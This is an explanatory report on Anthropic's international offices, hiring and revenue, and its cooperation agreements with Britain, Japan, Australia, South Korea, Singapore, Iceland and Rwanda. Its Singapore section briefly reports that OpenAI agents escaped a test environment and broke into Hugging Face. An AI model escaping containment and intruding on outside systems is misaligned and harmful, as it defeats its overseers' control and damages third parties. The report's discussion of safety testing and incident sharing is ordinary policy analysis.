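# Anthropic's offices and government agreements outside the United States, 2024 to 2026

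## Where has Anthropic opened offices outside the United States, and when?

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops artificial intelligence. Siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, both formerly of OpenAI, founded it with five others in 2021. Its main product is Claude, a family of AI models that people use through a chat app and businesses build into their own software. Programmers also use a version called Claude Code, which writes and edits code. Anthropic is legally a public benefit corporation. According to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed ahead of a planned public share sale, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly.

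Since 2023 Anthropic has opened offices in eleven cities outside the United States and signed cooperation agreements with several governments. Most of these agreements are memoranda of understanding (MOUs), which state what two parties intend to do together and are normally not legally binding. Japan calls its version a memorandum of cooperation. Anthropic signed with Britain in February 2025, nearly two years after opening in London, but it signed with Japan, Australia, South Korea and Singapore within weeks of opening an office in each country.

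Several of the agreements involve an AI safety institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI models. Britain founded its institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Japan founded one in February 2024. As an example of the institutes' work, Anthropic cites the first joint American and British evaluation of one of its models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024.

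### Dates

Six of the eleven offices are in Europe and five in Asia-Pacific. In order of opening, as far as the dates allow:

| City | Announced | Opened | Senior figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | unclear | May 2023 | Pip White |
| Dublin | 19 March 2024 | 2024, day unclear | unclear |
| Zurich | unclear | early 2025 | Neil Houlsby |
| Tokyo | by 26 September 2025 | late October 2025 | Hidetoshi Tojo |
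| Bengaluru | October 2025 | 16 February 2026 | Irina Ghose |
| Sydney | about 11 March 2026 | week of 27 April 2026 | Theo Hourmouzis |
| Paris | about 7 November 2025 | by 28 May 2026 | Thomas Remy |
| Munich | about 7 November 2025 | by 28 May 2026 | unclear |
| Milan | unclear | 28 May 2026 | unclear |
| Seoul | 23 October 2025 | week of 17 June 2026 | KiYoung Choi |
| Singapore | 16 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 | Dale Finlay |

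Anthropic opened a small London office in May 2023, according to a passing mention in Silicon Republic's *Anthropic is the latest AI giant to open an office in Dublin* (19 March 2024), which is the best early evidence for the date. Anthropic announced its Dublin office, planned as its first in the European Union, before Claude was available there. A spokesman told The Irish Times, in *AI company Anthropic to open office in Dublin* (2024), that the company wanted a small presence in Ireland by the end of that year. It seems to have met that goal, since The Journal dates its European headquarters in Dublin to 2024, without giving an exact day. Anthropic opened an office in Zurich early in 2025.

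Anthropic said in October 2025 that it would open an office in Bengaluru in early 2026, and it did so on 16 February (Anthropic, 2026). On 23 October 2025 it said it would also open a Seoul office in early 2026 (Anthropic, 2025). It announced on 17 June 2026 that the Seoul office had just opened, at least a couple of months late (Anthropic, 2026). The announcement gave no reason. The search for a head of Korea may explain some of the delay, since the company named KiYoung Choi to the role only weeks before the opening. However, a similarly late appointment did not delay the Sydney office, which opened the same week that Anthropic named Theo Hourmouzis to run Australia and New Zealand (Anthropic, 2026).

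Anthropic's announcements don't reliably show which offices were open at a given time. When it announced plans for Paris and Munich in November 2025, Anthropic referred to "recent office openings in Tokyo, Seoul, and Bengaluru", although only Tokyo had opened. It also claimed offices in twelve cities. Four of those were American (San Francisco, Seattle, New York and Washington), and the total seems to reach twelve only if it includes Seoul, Bengaluru, Paris and Munich, none of which was open. Some press coverage repeated these errors. Tech.eu's *Anthropic to open offices in Paris and Munich* (2025) lists Seoul and Bengaluru among the company's existing offices. In March 2026 Anthropic described Sydney as its fourth Asia-Pacific office, counting Seoul, but Sydney opened before Seoul did. The count was correct by October 2026, when Singapore was the fifth.

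The opening dates also don't reliably show when work in a country began, because Anthropic tends to hire staff before opening an office. It had a head of Japan before it had a Tokyo office. In June 2026 it was advertising jobs in Singapore, including one for a research economist, and according to Mothership (2026) it declined to tell The Straits Times whether it planned an office there. It announced a Singapore office three months later and opened it four weeks after that.

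### What the offices do

Most of the offices exist to sell Claude and help customers use it. Chris Ciauri, Anthropic's managing director for international business, told Reuters that the Milan office would start with sales, marketing and technical support for clients such as the insurer Generali and the tyre maker Pirelli (Pollina, 2026, *Anthropic to boost hiring in Europe after opening Milan office*). He said it would also have policy staff, because AI and ethics are so widely discussed in Italy. The Bengaluru office gives engineering advice to Indian companies building products on Claude. The Seoul team's job is to find business partners, deal with government and research institutions, and support the country's many Claude developers.

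The careers of the people in charge fit the same pattern. Ciauri ran Google Cloud's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and before that built up Salesforce's business there. Hourmouzis and Choi both came from Snowflake, a data software company. Thomas Remy, who covers southern Europe, the Middle East and Africa from Paris, spent eleven years at Google Cloud. Pip White, who covers Britain, Ireland and northern Europe from London, worked at Salesforce, Google and Slack. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) identifies Dale Finlay, the senior figure in Singapore, as general manager for ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc.

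The Zurich office, led by the AI scientist Neil Houlsby, is small and does research rather than commercial work. The London office does both, with about 60 AI researchers alongside its commercial staff.

Dublin has a regulatory role that the other offices lack. Anthropic said in 2024 that it hoped to make Ireland its "main establishment" in the EU. Under EU data protection law, the authority in the country of a company's main establishment takes the lead in supervising how the company handles personal data across the EU. Anthropic attributed the choice to Ireland's technology industry and experienced workforce, but its first Dublin vacancies were in legal work, sales and human resources, which would suit both a legal and a commercial base.

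Several offices work with governments as a secondary task. Anthropic described Paris and Munich as hubs for "policy collaboration" and commercial growth. It gave the Sydney team the more specific task of delivering on the commitments in the MOU with Australia. Anthropic was also considering adding computing capacity in Australia through partners, because businesses and government agencies there kept asking for it, particularly those that must keep their data in the country.

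### Hiring and headcount

The hiring plan that accompanied much of this expansion dates from 2025. On 26 September of that year, Anthropic announced Ciauri's appointment and more than 100 roles in Dublin, London and Zurich. It had already announced these roles, then described as over 100 European jobs mainly in Dublin and London, when it appointed Guillaume Princen as head of EMEA, which UKTN's *Anthropic expands London team in European push* (2025) dates to 8 April. In September it also promised to triple its international workforce and to make the applied AI team, which helps customers use Claude, five times as big within the year, as Malay Mail (2025) reported. Pollina mentions a plan to triple international staff again in May 2026 but gives no starting number, so it is hard to say how much of the original plan the company had carried out by then.

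The few available figures suggest fast growth. Anthropic had nearly 200 employees in all of Europe in November 2025. Five months later it had more than 200 in London alone, according to IT Channel Oxygen's *All aboard Claude* (2026). In March 2026 the company said it would add 200 people in Dublin by 2027, in engineering, sales, finance, legal and compliance, and operations. IDA Ireland's *Anthropic announces 200 new jobs in Ireland* (2026) puts the new office there at 21,000 square feet, six times the size of the old one.

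London's expansion is much bigger. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a new 158,000-square-foot office at Regent's Place, with room for about 800 people. Anthropic did not commit to hiring that many, though Ciauri came close a few weeks later, telling Reuters that "we'll have 800 employees there".

GMT8 Press (2026) reported that the expansion came after active lobbying by the British government, at a time when Anthropic was in dispute with the Pentagon over the military use of its models. It would make sense for another government to court an American company during such a dispute, but I would not put much weight on this report. It is a newsflash of a few lines that names no minister, and it wrongly calls White, the head of "EMEA North", the head of Europe, the Middle East and North Africa.

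Rivalry could explain the timing just as well, since OpenAI had announced its own London office days earlier, according to SQ Magazine. White publicly cited Britain's AI talent and its "institutions that understand what's at stake with AI safety", in a statement that Quinn reproduces in *Anthropic Announces Major UK Expansion*.

Headcounts for the Asia-Pacific offices are scarce. Anthropic gave none when it opened its Singapore office. *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's promise of roughly 200 roles there. The latest company-wide figure is about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to the share-sale filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). London's roughly 200 employees in the spring would be about 4% of that total, though the office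 has probably grown since.

### The commercial case

Anthropic attributes the expansion to demand, and nearly all the figures are its own. In September 2025 it said nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude was outside the United States, citing its Economic Index, the data it publishes on how people and businesses use Claude. Use per person was higher in South Korea, Australia and Singapore than in the United States. Anthropic also said it had more than 300,000 business customers worldwide, up from under 1,000 two years before.

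The choice of cities follows these usage figures fairly closely. India had more consumer use than any country except the United States. Australia ranked fourth in use relative to population when Anthropic announced the Sydney office, and by September 2026 it ranked first and Singapore second out of 121 countries (Ang, 2026, *Anthropic will open its Singapore office in October*).

Anthropic has published revenue growth rates for its regions but not the amounts. It said in October 2025 that run-rate revenue in Asia-Pacific (recent sales projected over a full year) had grown more than tenfold in a year, and that the number of customers there worth over $100,000 a year had grown eightfold. Indian run-rate revenue doubled between October 2025 and February 2026. For EMEA, the company reported growth of more than ninefold in November 2025 and elevenfold in March 2026.

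These growth multiples suggest that Asia-Pacific and Europe grew roughly as fast as Anthropic as a whole, whose run-rate revenue had grown more than tenfold a year for three years, reaching $14 billion by March 2026. Anthropic called EMEA its fastest-growing region in November 2025, citing growth of "more than 9x", which is hard to reconcile with the more than 10x it had reported for Asia-Pacific a couple of weeks earlier.

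About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese news brief on the share-sale filing. That is far below the nearly 80% of consumer use that is outside the country. Part of the gap exists because most revenue doesn't come from consumers; subscriptions brought in less than a fifth. The new offices are presumably meant to address the rest by getting large companies to pay for Claude in countries where many people already use it.

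## What did Britain and Anthropic agree in February 2025, and what came of it?

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, and Dario Amodei signed Britain's memorandum of understanding (MOU) with Anthropic on 13 February 2025. The government published it on 14 February. Anthropic announced it the same day and wrote that it had signed "today", but the signed text is dated 13 February. Kyle signed for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then ran both AI policy and the government's website, GOV.UK.

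### The text

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is about 400 words long and opens with shared aims. Both sides call advanced AI a "defining opportunity" and want to develop and use it responsibly, in ways that improve public services and spread the economic gains.

The second section says the two sides were already exploring how AI could help people find government information and use public services online, and hoped to develop good practice for the public sector. In this section the government makes its only separate promise, to put public needs, privacy and trust first when it designs such services. The section also says that DSIT and Anthropic "will continue" their research with the AI Security Institute into the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. This extends an existing relationship but gives the institute no new right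 to see Anthropic's models.

The third section lists areas to explore later. One is scientific research, combining Anthropic's AI with British expertise and data. Another is "securing the supply chain for advanced AI and the UK's future infrastructure", with no indication of whether this means chips, data centres or electricity. Anthropic's tools would also support British startups and universities, and the government would use the company's Economic Index to track how AI is entering the economy. These last two items at least identify something Anthropic would supply, though not how much, when or at what price.

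The MOU's closing lines describe it as "voluntary, not legally binding" and say it "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions", which presumably means that signing neither earns Anthropic government contracts nor rules it out of them. The text contains no budget, deadline, end date or exclusivity clause. Meyer reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025) that the government planned from the start to seek similar partnerships with other AI companies.

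### The renamed institute

The UK government announced the MOU in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, most of which concerns the AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute that day. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The MOU, signed the day before the announcement, already uses the new name, so officials had evidently prepared the agreement and the renaming together.

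The timing shaped how the press interpreted the change. Kyle announced it at the Munich Security Conference, days after Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. JD Vance, the US vice president, had said at the summit that he was there to discuss AI opportunity instead of AI safety. Meyer concluded that Britain was aligning itself with the Trump administration, and that the institute had stopped watching for social harms and, apparently, for AI that escapes human control. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* presented the change as a hint that Britain would pursue innovation with little regulation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for harms such as discrimination.

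The government denied that much had changed. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. In a letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that other DSIT programmes were dealing with bias, and that the country must consider risks from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

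The critics seem right about bias and wrong about loss of control. The institute had invited grant applications on AI's effects on society, so dropping that subject was a real change, even if another part of the department took it on. But Kyle's letter shows that he still wanted the institute to take loss of control seriously.

### How Anthropic won the GOV.UK work

The main result of the MOU so far is an AI assistant for GOV.UK. It is meant to be an agent that guides people through government processes and eventually completes some steps for them. It is separate from GOV.UK Chat, an older tool that also runs on Claude and answers questions using published government guidance.

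DSIT began looking for a company less than six weeks after the signing. Its notice of 25 March 2025, *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies*, invited firms with their own large language models. Consultancies and firms that install other companies' AI could take part only with a partner. The notice set out three stages, Scan, Pilot and Scale, with "go/no-go gates" within and between them. DSIT had already worked with AI vendors to carry out Scan, a study of what the technology could do.

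In August the government publicly asked leading AI companies to lend it specialists, who would spend six to twelve months building a prototype with government staff. The government would own the product, according to the UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*. The tender, DSIT's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), was an open competition that ran from 18 August to 12 September for a contract valued at £0. The trade association techUK explained in *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (2025) that the value was zero because the winner would work without pay for a year, and that paid contracts for tasks such as integration and security would probably follow.

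The UK government named Anthropic as its partner on 27 January 2026, in *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*. It's hard to tell how strong the competition was. In March 2026, DSIT's procurement record for the project still had only the market notice and the tender, and no award notice, so it didn't show who else had bid or why Anthropic won. Few companies have their own advanced models, and not all of those would do this work for free.

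The MOU probably helped Anthropic win the contract, though it gave the company no claim to it. Anthropic says it had been working with DSIT on AI in government services since they signed the MOU, and calls the assistant "one of the first major outcomes of that work". By the time the tender opened, the company had had six months to learn what the department wanted.

### The assistant and its pilot

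The first users are people looking for work. DSIT's original notice described a service for 16 to 34-year-olds who needed help with education, apprenticeships and careers, but by August 2025 the tender covered anyone entering or re-entering the workforce. The assistant is supposed to give career advice, help people find training, explain what support they can get and direct them to the right service. It also remembers earlier conversations, so returning users don't have to start again.

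That memory makes privacy more important than it is for an ordinary chatbot. Use of the assistant is optional, and Anthropic says that people will control what it remembers and can opt out at any time. In February 2026, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in the House of Lords, said that such pilots run in controlled environments overseen by data protection officers, and that contracts contain break clauses (Parallel Parliament, *Electronic Government*, 2026). The government will expand a pilot only if it produces measurable benefits for users and meets data protection standards.

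The official statements about the pilot's timing are hard to reconcile. In January 2026 the government expected it to begin "later this year". On 16 March Ian Murray, the minister responsible, told Parliament that the pilot was already under way and would be "concluding soon", according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). He also said that officials would next "evaluate the concept", so the most likely explanation is that he was referring to an early trial of the idea and the January announcement referred to a later test with the public.

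As of early December 2026, the assistant is a pilot, and the government does not appear to have published that evaluation or any decision about what comes next. The contract period in the tender ended on 1 October 2026, with a possible extension to April 2027. DSIT first planned a national rollout for 2026/27, but the date had already slipped to late 2027 at the earliest by the time the tender opened.

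GOV.UK Chat has gone further. More than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions in two public pilots, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Those pilots are weak evidence about the assistant, because answering questions from official guidance is much easier than managing someone's search for work.

A government reorganisation may have slowed the work. In July 2026 a new prime minister broke up DSIT, the department that had signed the MOU. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* says the AI Security Institute and responsibility for AI in the public sector moved to the Cabinet Office. The Government Digital Service, which was building the assistant with Anthropic, went to the culture department. The security research has survived the move. A written answer of 3 December in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026) says the institute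 still has strong ties with Anthropic and tests leading models before release.

The future of the job-seeking work is less clear. The government announced new AI tools to guide young people into jobs, apprenticeships and training in *Government's top AI engineers to help Liverpool's young people into work* (Cabinet Office, 2026), published in November. Their purpose is very close to the assistant's original one, but it is unclear whether the two projects are connected.

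### Dependence on a foreign supplier

Critics worry that Britain is coming to rely on a few American technology companies for basic public services. In June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) called the government "worryingly comfortable" with its dependence on a few large suppliers and described reliance on overseas firms as a weakness that adversaries could exploit. Its examples were Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, AWS.

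Nine days later the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable models at the time. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* (2026) reported that the order had raised concern about Britain's over-reliance on American technology. In September the founder of GOV.UK warned that the country risked becoming "dangerously dependent" on a handful of foreign companies (Koopman, *GOV.UK founder warns Britain is 'dangerously dependent' on foreign AI*, 2026). The government had credited the Anthropic MOU to a new team called the Sovereign AI unit, which probably added to these concerns.

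This criticism applies poorly to the MOU itself, which doesn't commit Britain to buy anything and which either side could leave without legal consequences. Anthropic didn't get special treatment for long either, because the government later signed MOUs with OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In March 2026 an MP asked whether any of the three companies had agreed to specific, measurable deliverables. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, named none, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He instead cited work in progress on Anthropic's assistant for GOV.UK and OpenAI's project with the Ministry of Justice. He didn't mention anything from the parts of the Anthropic MOU on science, supply chains or startups.

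Having three partners protects Britain if one of them raises its prices or falls behind. It offers much less protection against the American government, since OpenAI is American and Google owns DeepMind.

Any real dependence would come from the systems that the government builds, and the evidence on those is mixed. Officials can change models, as they did with GOV.UK Chat. Early versions used OpenAI's models before the team moved to Claude, as Baroness Lloyd explained in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025). The model is fairly replaceable because the government's own software finds the relevant guidance and passes it to the model. The June order also would not have cut off the version that DSIT documented in October 2025, because it ran on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.

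The assistant would probably be harder to move to another supplier. The government keeps the intellectual property in its pilots to avoid being locked in, and Anthropic's engineers are supposed to leave civil servants able to maintain the system by themselves. But the government doesn't own Claude. A break clause lets it leave, but if officials replaced the model, they would have to check again that the assistant gave sound advice and took the right actions across every service it dealt with. Because of the free pilot, Anthropic will also know the system better than any rival by the time there is a paid contract to bid for.

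Personal ties have also caused trouble. Matt Clifford, who chaired the government's research funding agency ARIA, took a job at Anthropic that became public on 2 September 2026. Onwurah's committee wrote to ministers two days later (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026), and on 6 September Clifford decided to step down. The science minister, McDonald (2026), replied that officials had known of the move since 31 July and had agreed safeguards in August. Clifford would stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, and ARIA would agree no partnerships with Anthropic until then.

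## What has Anthropic agreed with Japan, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and other governments?

After its agreement with Britain, Anthropic signed cooperation agreements with Japan in October 2025, Australia in April 2026, South Korea in June 2026 and Singapore in October 2026. Only Australia appears to have published the full text of its agreement. The terms of the other three come from official summaries, statements by the people involved and press reports, so it is harder to tell how firmly either side committed.

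### Japan

Japan's AI Safety Institute, directed by Akiko Murakami, signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on 29 October 2025, the week the company opened its Tokyo office. Dario Amodei travelled to Tokyo to sign for Anthropic. According to the institute's notice, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025), the two sides agreed to exchange information and best practice on how companies evaluate the capabilities, limitations and risks of AI models. They also agreed to keep discussing where the technology is heading and to support work on testing tools and benchmarks that could be used internationally.

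This agreement is about methods. For example, two organisations can compare how they measure a model's ability to help with a cyber-attack without either testing the other's model. The summary doesn't mention access to Claude, economic data or government use of AI. A safety institute signed Japan's agreement, while ministries signed the others, which probably explains why Japan's is so narrow.

Anthropic similarly described the memorandum as an agreement to cooperate on evaluation methods and on monitoring new trends. That same week, the company joined the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which supports an international framework for safe AI development that Anthropic had signed in 2023.

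By the following spring, Anthropic was listing Japan with the United States and Britain as countries where "early access and technical information sharing" had helped governments form their own view of advanced AI. But the institute's summary includes no promise of early access. Japan may have had it under some other arrangement, or Anthropic may have been generalising from the other two countries.

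### Australia

Tim Ayres, Australia's minister for industry and innovation and for science, signed an MOU with Amodei on 1 April 2026. Anthropic dated its announcement 31 March because it was still that day in San Francisco. The Australian Government (2026) published the full text on the day of signing. The MOU is meant to advance the National AI Plan, the government's framework for capturing the economic benefits of AI, spreading them and keeping Australians safe. Much of it follows the 2025 British MOU, including the items on Anthropic's Economic Index, supply chains, startups and public services.

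The main safety clause provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies that work on AI safety and security, among them Australia's own AI Safety Institute, so that both sides understand in the same way what new AI systems can do and what opportunities and risks they bring. The clause has no main verb, so it doesn't establish who has to do what. It depends on an earlier line in which both parties "intend to cooperate".

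The MOU uses the word "will" three times, each time for a commitment by Anthropic: to explore opportunities to expand in Australia and work with its research institutions, to align its Australian operations with the government's expectations for data centres and AI infrastructure, and to promote and support skills development for workers. The data centre commitment is the firmest, because the government's expectations are set out in a separate document and someone could check Anthropic's conduct against them. The commitment to explore opportunities is almost impossible to break. Anthropic also says it is "committed to upholding Australia's laws and values", which adds little because it has to obey Australian law anyway.

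Elsewhere the verbs are weaker. Anthropic "recognises" the importance of expanding Australia's energy supply and "welcomes opportunities" to discuss infrastructure planning. It "intends to take steps towards ensuring" that local industry and researchers benefit from access to its infrastructure, but does not promise them access. Several other clauses begin with words such as "forecasting" or "powering" and have no subject.

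The clause on the public service also covers only exploring opportunities, including training officials, finding good uses for AI and "ensuring Anthropic models reflect democratic values". The last is much more ambitious than the others, and the text contains nothing about how anyone would check it.

The Australian government makes no separate promise anywhere in the text, whereas the British government made one in its MOU.

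Australia and Anthropic describe their MOU as "a statement of intent" that is "not intended to have legal effect". It gives Anthropic no preference in government procurement, grant programmes or regulatory decisions. The equivalent exclusion in Britain's agreement covers only procurement. Australia can still work with other companies in the same way, and neither party commits to any future arrangement.

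The MOU has no clauses on confidentiality, duration or how to end it. Either side could stop cooperating anyway, so the lack of an exit clause hardly matters. Confidentiality matters more because an institute that tested an unreleased model would learn commercial secrets and possibly dangerous technical details. Anthropic would presumably want a confidentiality agreement first. Under the MOU, the parties can make separate arrangements for particular areas of work. Any terms on access and secrecy would probably be in one of those, and the public might never see them.

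Anthropic (2026) wrote that it would share its findings on new model capabilities and risks and "participate in joint safety and security evaluations". The signed text contains neither promise. Joint evaluations could count as "technical exchanges and collaborations", so the two documents don't contradict each other, but no clause entitles Australia to joint evaluations.

Anthropic also said it would share Economic Index data with the Australian government to help track AI adoption and its effects on workers, but in the MOU the parties only plan to use the index to study productivity and wider effects, especially in natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and financial services. Since Anthropic already publishes the index, it is unclear whether Australia will receive anything that other countries don't.

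The MOU contains no money. Alongside it, Anthropic announced AUD 3 million in credits for using Claude, divided among four research institutions:

- The Australian National University (ANU) is using Claude to analyse genetic data on rare diseases and is building it into computing courses.
- The Garvan Institute of Medical Research will study how genetic variation affects particular types of cell, and will help automate the genetic analysis that slows the diagnosis of sick children.
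- Murdoch Children's Research Institute, a partner in the diagnosis project, will also look for treatments for childhood heart disease.
- Curtin University's data science institute will use Claude in research projects ranging from health sciences to law.

Credits presumably cost Anthropic less than the same amount in cash, and they get researchers used to its product. The announcement from ANU (2026) praises how quickly Claude Code lets its staff build research tools, but ANU is a recipient of the credits and was writing at the start of the partnership. That week, Anthropic also began offering up to US$50,000 in credits to venture-backed startups in fields such as drug discovery and climate modelling.

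### South Korea

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT signed its MOU with Anthropic on 18 June 2026, the day after the company announced its Seoul office. Lee Do-gyu, head of the ministry's ICT policy office, and Anthropic's Chris Ciauri signed it, according to 박 (2026), in *과기정통부-앤트로픽, AI 안전·사이버 보안 업무협약 체결*. Digital Today reported that the ministry announced the MOU on a Wednesday, which would be 17 June, but the caption to the ministry's photograph of the signing gives the 18th. Neither side appears to have published the text.

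The agreement grew out of a February meeting between Amodei and Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister and science minister, at an AI summit in India. The talks then became more urgent because South Korean officials worried that Anthropic's Mythos model could undermine existing security systems. At a meeting in May, they asked Anthropic for information to help the country deal with weaknesses in advance, according to Asia Business Daily's *MSIT and Anthropic Discuss 'Mythos' Issues* (2026). The heads of South Korea's AI Safety Institute and an official from its internet security agency took part in the May meeting.

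The fullest account of the terms is in 김 (2026), *정부, 앤트로픽과 'AI 안전' 협력 체결…글로벌 AI 동맹 확대*. Anthropic and the South Korean institute plan to evaluate the safety of AI models and of autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Their tests will include red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The two sides will also assess safety and misuse risks in Korean, which is useful because safeguards that work in English can be weaker in other languages. On cybersecurity, they plan to study how AI affects attack and defence, look for vulnerabilities in industries such as finance, and share threat information quickly.

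These terms are more specific than Australia's, but they come from descriptions of the South Korean MOU. Anthropic's description of the Australian MOU was more specific than its text, so the South Korean MOU may use equally noncommittal verbs.

The two sides also emphasised different things. Anthropic introduced the MOU as support for "the safe and responsible adoption of AI across the public sector" before mentioning safety tests and cyber threats, while the ministry's account was mostly about safety and security. The difference is not surprising, since Anthropic wants government customers and the ministry wanted help with a security problem that Anthropic's model had made worse.

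Six days before the signing, the US export control directive cut South Korean agencies and companies off from Mythos, as Hong (2026) reported in *South Korea's Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos' Restricted by U.S. Export Controls*. They had only recently joined Project Glasswing, the security alliance through which Anthropic gave partners access to the model. The United States had lifted the controls by 1 July, but the South Korean government still had no confirmed information about when the cooperation would resume, according to 안 (2026) in *美정부, '앤트로픽 AI 수출통제' 해제…韓 글래스윙 협력 재개되나*.

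South Korea, like Britain, has not relied on Anthropic alone. It already had partnerships with Nvidia, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Separately from the MOU, Anthropic offered access to Claude to up to 60 researchers affiliated with the National AI Research Lab, a consortium of South Korean universities. Their subjects include AI safety, model evaluation and robustness. Their work may produce more public evidence about Claude than the MOU does, because academics usually publish their results.

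### Singapore

Benjamin Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, signed an MOU with Singapore on 14 October 2026, at the opening of the company's office there. Chng Kai Fong, the top civil servant at the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, signed for the government. The full text does not appear to be public.

Constantin reported that Anthropic and Singapore's government plan technical exchanges on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response. Anthropic also offered Economic Index data and help with skills training. Telecompaper's *Anthropic opens Singapore office and agrees AI cooperation with govt* also mentions support for small firms and joint research on AI adoption.

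The published descriptions of the earlier agreements do not mention incident response, meaning what to do when an AI system causes harm or escapes control. The subject had become pressing by October, after OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Koh reported that Singapore's senior minister, K. Shanmugam, had called on AI companies to share information about such incidents promptly. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for Asia-Pacific, replied that the company would do so "as quickly as we responsibly can". That leaves Anthropic to decide what is responsible, and no account of the MOU mentions a deadline.

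Sellitto said the MOU covers testing and evaluation but does not give Singapore priority access to Anthropic's frontier models before their commercial release (Young and Yeo, 2026, *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*). The evaluation work is therefore likely to concern models already on the market, unless the parties later agree otherwise. Mann also said Anthropic was working to bring its frontier models "on soil" in Singapore, which presumably means running them in local data centres, but he gave no date.

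The MOU formalises work that began in 2023. Anthropic had already carried out a red-teaming project in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil with Singaporean institutions. In the week of the signing, it held a session with Singapore's AI Safety Institute to train government and civil society experts in evaluating models.

Singapore has a financial stake in Anthropic through its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, which first invested in September 2025 and led a US$30 billion funding round in February 2026. More than 1,500 officers at the government's technology agency also use Claude Code. Different public bodies make the investments, buy the software and test the models, and there is no sign that GIC influenced the MOU. Even so, a damaging evaluation of Claude would be more awkward for Singapore than for a government that has not invested in Anthropic.

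### Comparing the terms

The table compares the four agreements with the British one. For agreements whose text is unpublished, the entries rely on what the parties or the press reported.

| Country | Evaluation | Information on risks | Economic data | Public-sector use | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Continue research with the AI Security Institute | Research on security risks | Use of Economic Index | Online public services | Not legally binding |
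| Japan | Exchange of evaluation methods | Exchange of views on trends | None reported | None reported | Unclear; text unpublished |
| Australia | Technical exchanges; no explicit evaluations | Shared understanding of risks | Economic Index, with four priority sectors | Explore uses and training | No legal effect |
| South Korea | Korean-language safety tests; red-teaming of agents | Fast sharing of cyber-threat information | None reported | Safe adoption | Unclear; text unpublished |
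| Singapore | Exchanges on evaluation and testing standards | Exchanges on incident response | Economic Index | Responsible adoption | Unclear; text unpublished |

The three unpublished agreements are probably non-binding too, as such documents usually are. The South Korean and Singaporean terms address cyber threats and autonomous agents more directly than the earlier ones, more likely because of the events of 2026 than because Anthropic changed its standard offer.

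None of the four agreements appears to have led to a published evaluation of Claude. Japan's is the oldest, at 13 months, and it doesn't seem to have produced a joint benchmark or testing tool either. In Australia, the visible activity is the research partnerships, which are outside the MOU. Singapore's agreement is less than two months old, so it is too early to expect much from it.

This is only weak evidence that little is happening, because government testers often give their findings to a company privately, though they can publish them when they want to. The American and British institutes released their joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet three months before Britain had an MOU with Anthropic. Serious testing evidently doesn't require such an agreement, and it is not yet clear that having one makes testing more likely.

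### Agreements about using Claude

Anthropic has also made agreements with governments that only want to use its product. Days after the signing in Tokyo, it announced a national pilot with Iceland's Ministry of Education and Children. Werner (2025) reports in *Anthropic Expands Global Public-Sector Footprint With Japan AI Safety Agreement* that teachers across the country would get Claude, with training and support, to help them plan lessons and adapt materials for individual students. The education minister, Guðmundur Ingi Kristinsson, said it was important to use AI's power while preventing harm. The pilot tests whether Claude is useful and safe in schools, but it gives Iceland no role in studying what Anthropic's most advanced models can do.

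Rwanda's agreement is called an MOU, like the Asia-Pacific ones. Anthropic (2026) announced it on 17 February 2026 as its first government MOU in Africa to cover several sectors. Anthropic will support the health ministry's efforts to eliminate cervical cancer and reduce malaria and maternal deaths, and government software developers will use Claude. Citizen Digital's *Rwanda signs deal with Anthropic to incorporate AI in public sector systems* reported that educators will get 2,000 Claude Pro licences and public servants will get AI training.

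The Government of Rwanda presents the MOU as a way to fit technical support and AI deployment to its development priorities. Neither party mentions evaluating models for dangerous capabilities. The agreement is otherwise more concrete than the four with Asia-Pacific governments, because it lasts three years and specifies how many licences Anthropic will provide. It should be fairly easy to tell in 2029 whether Anthropic delivered them.

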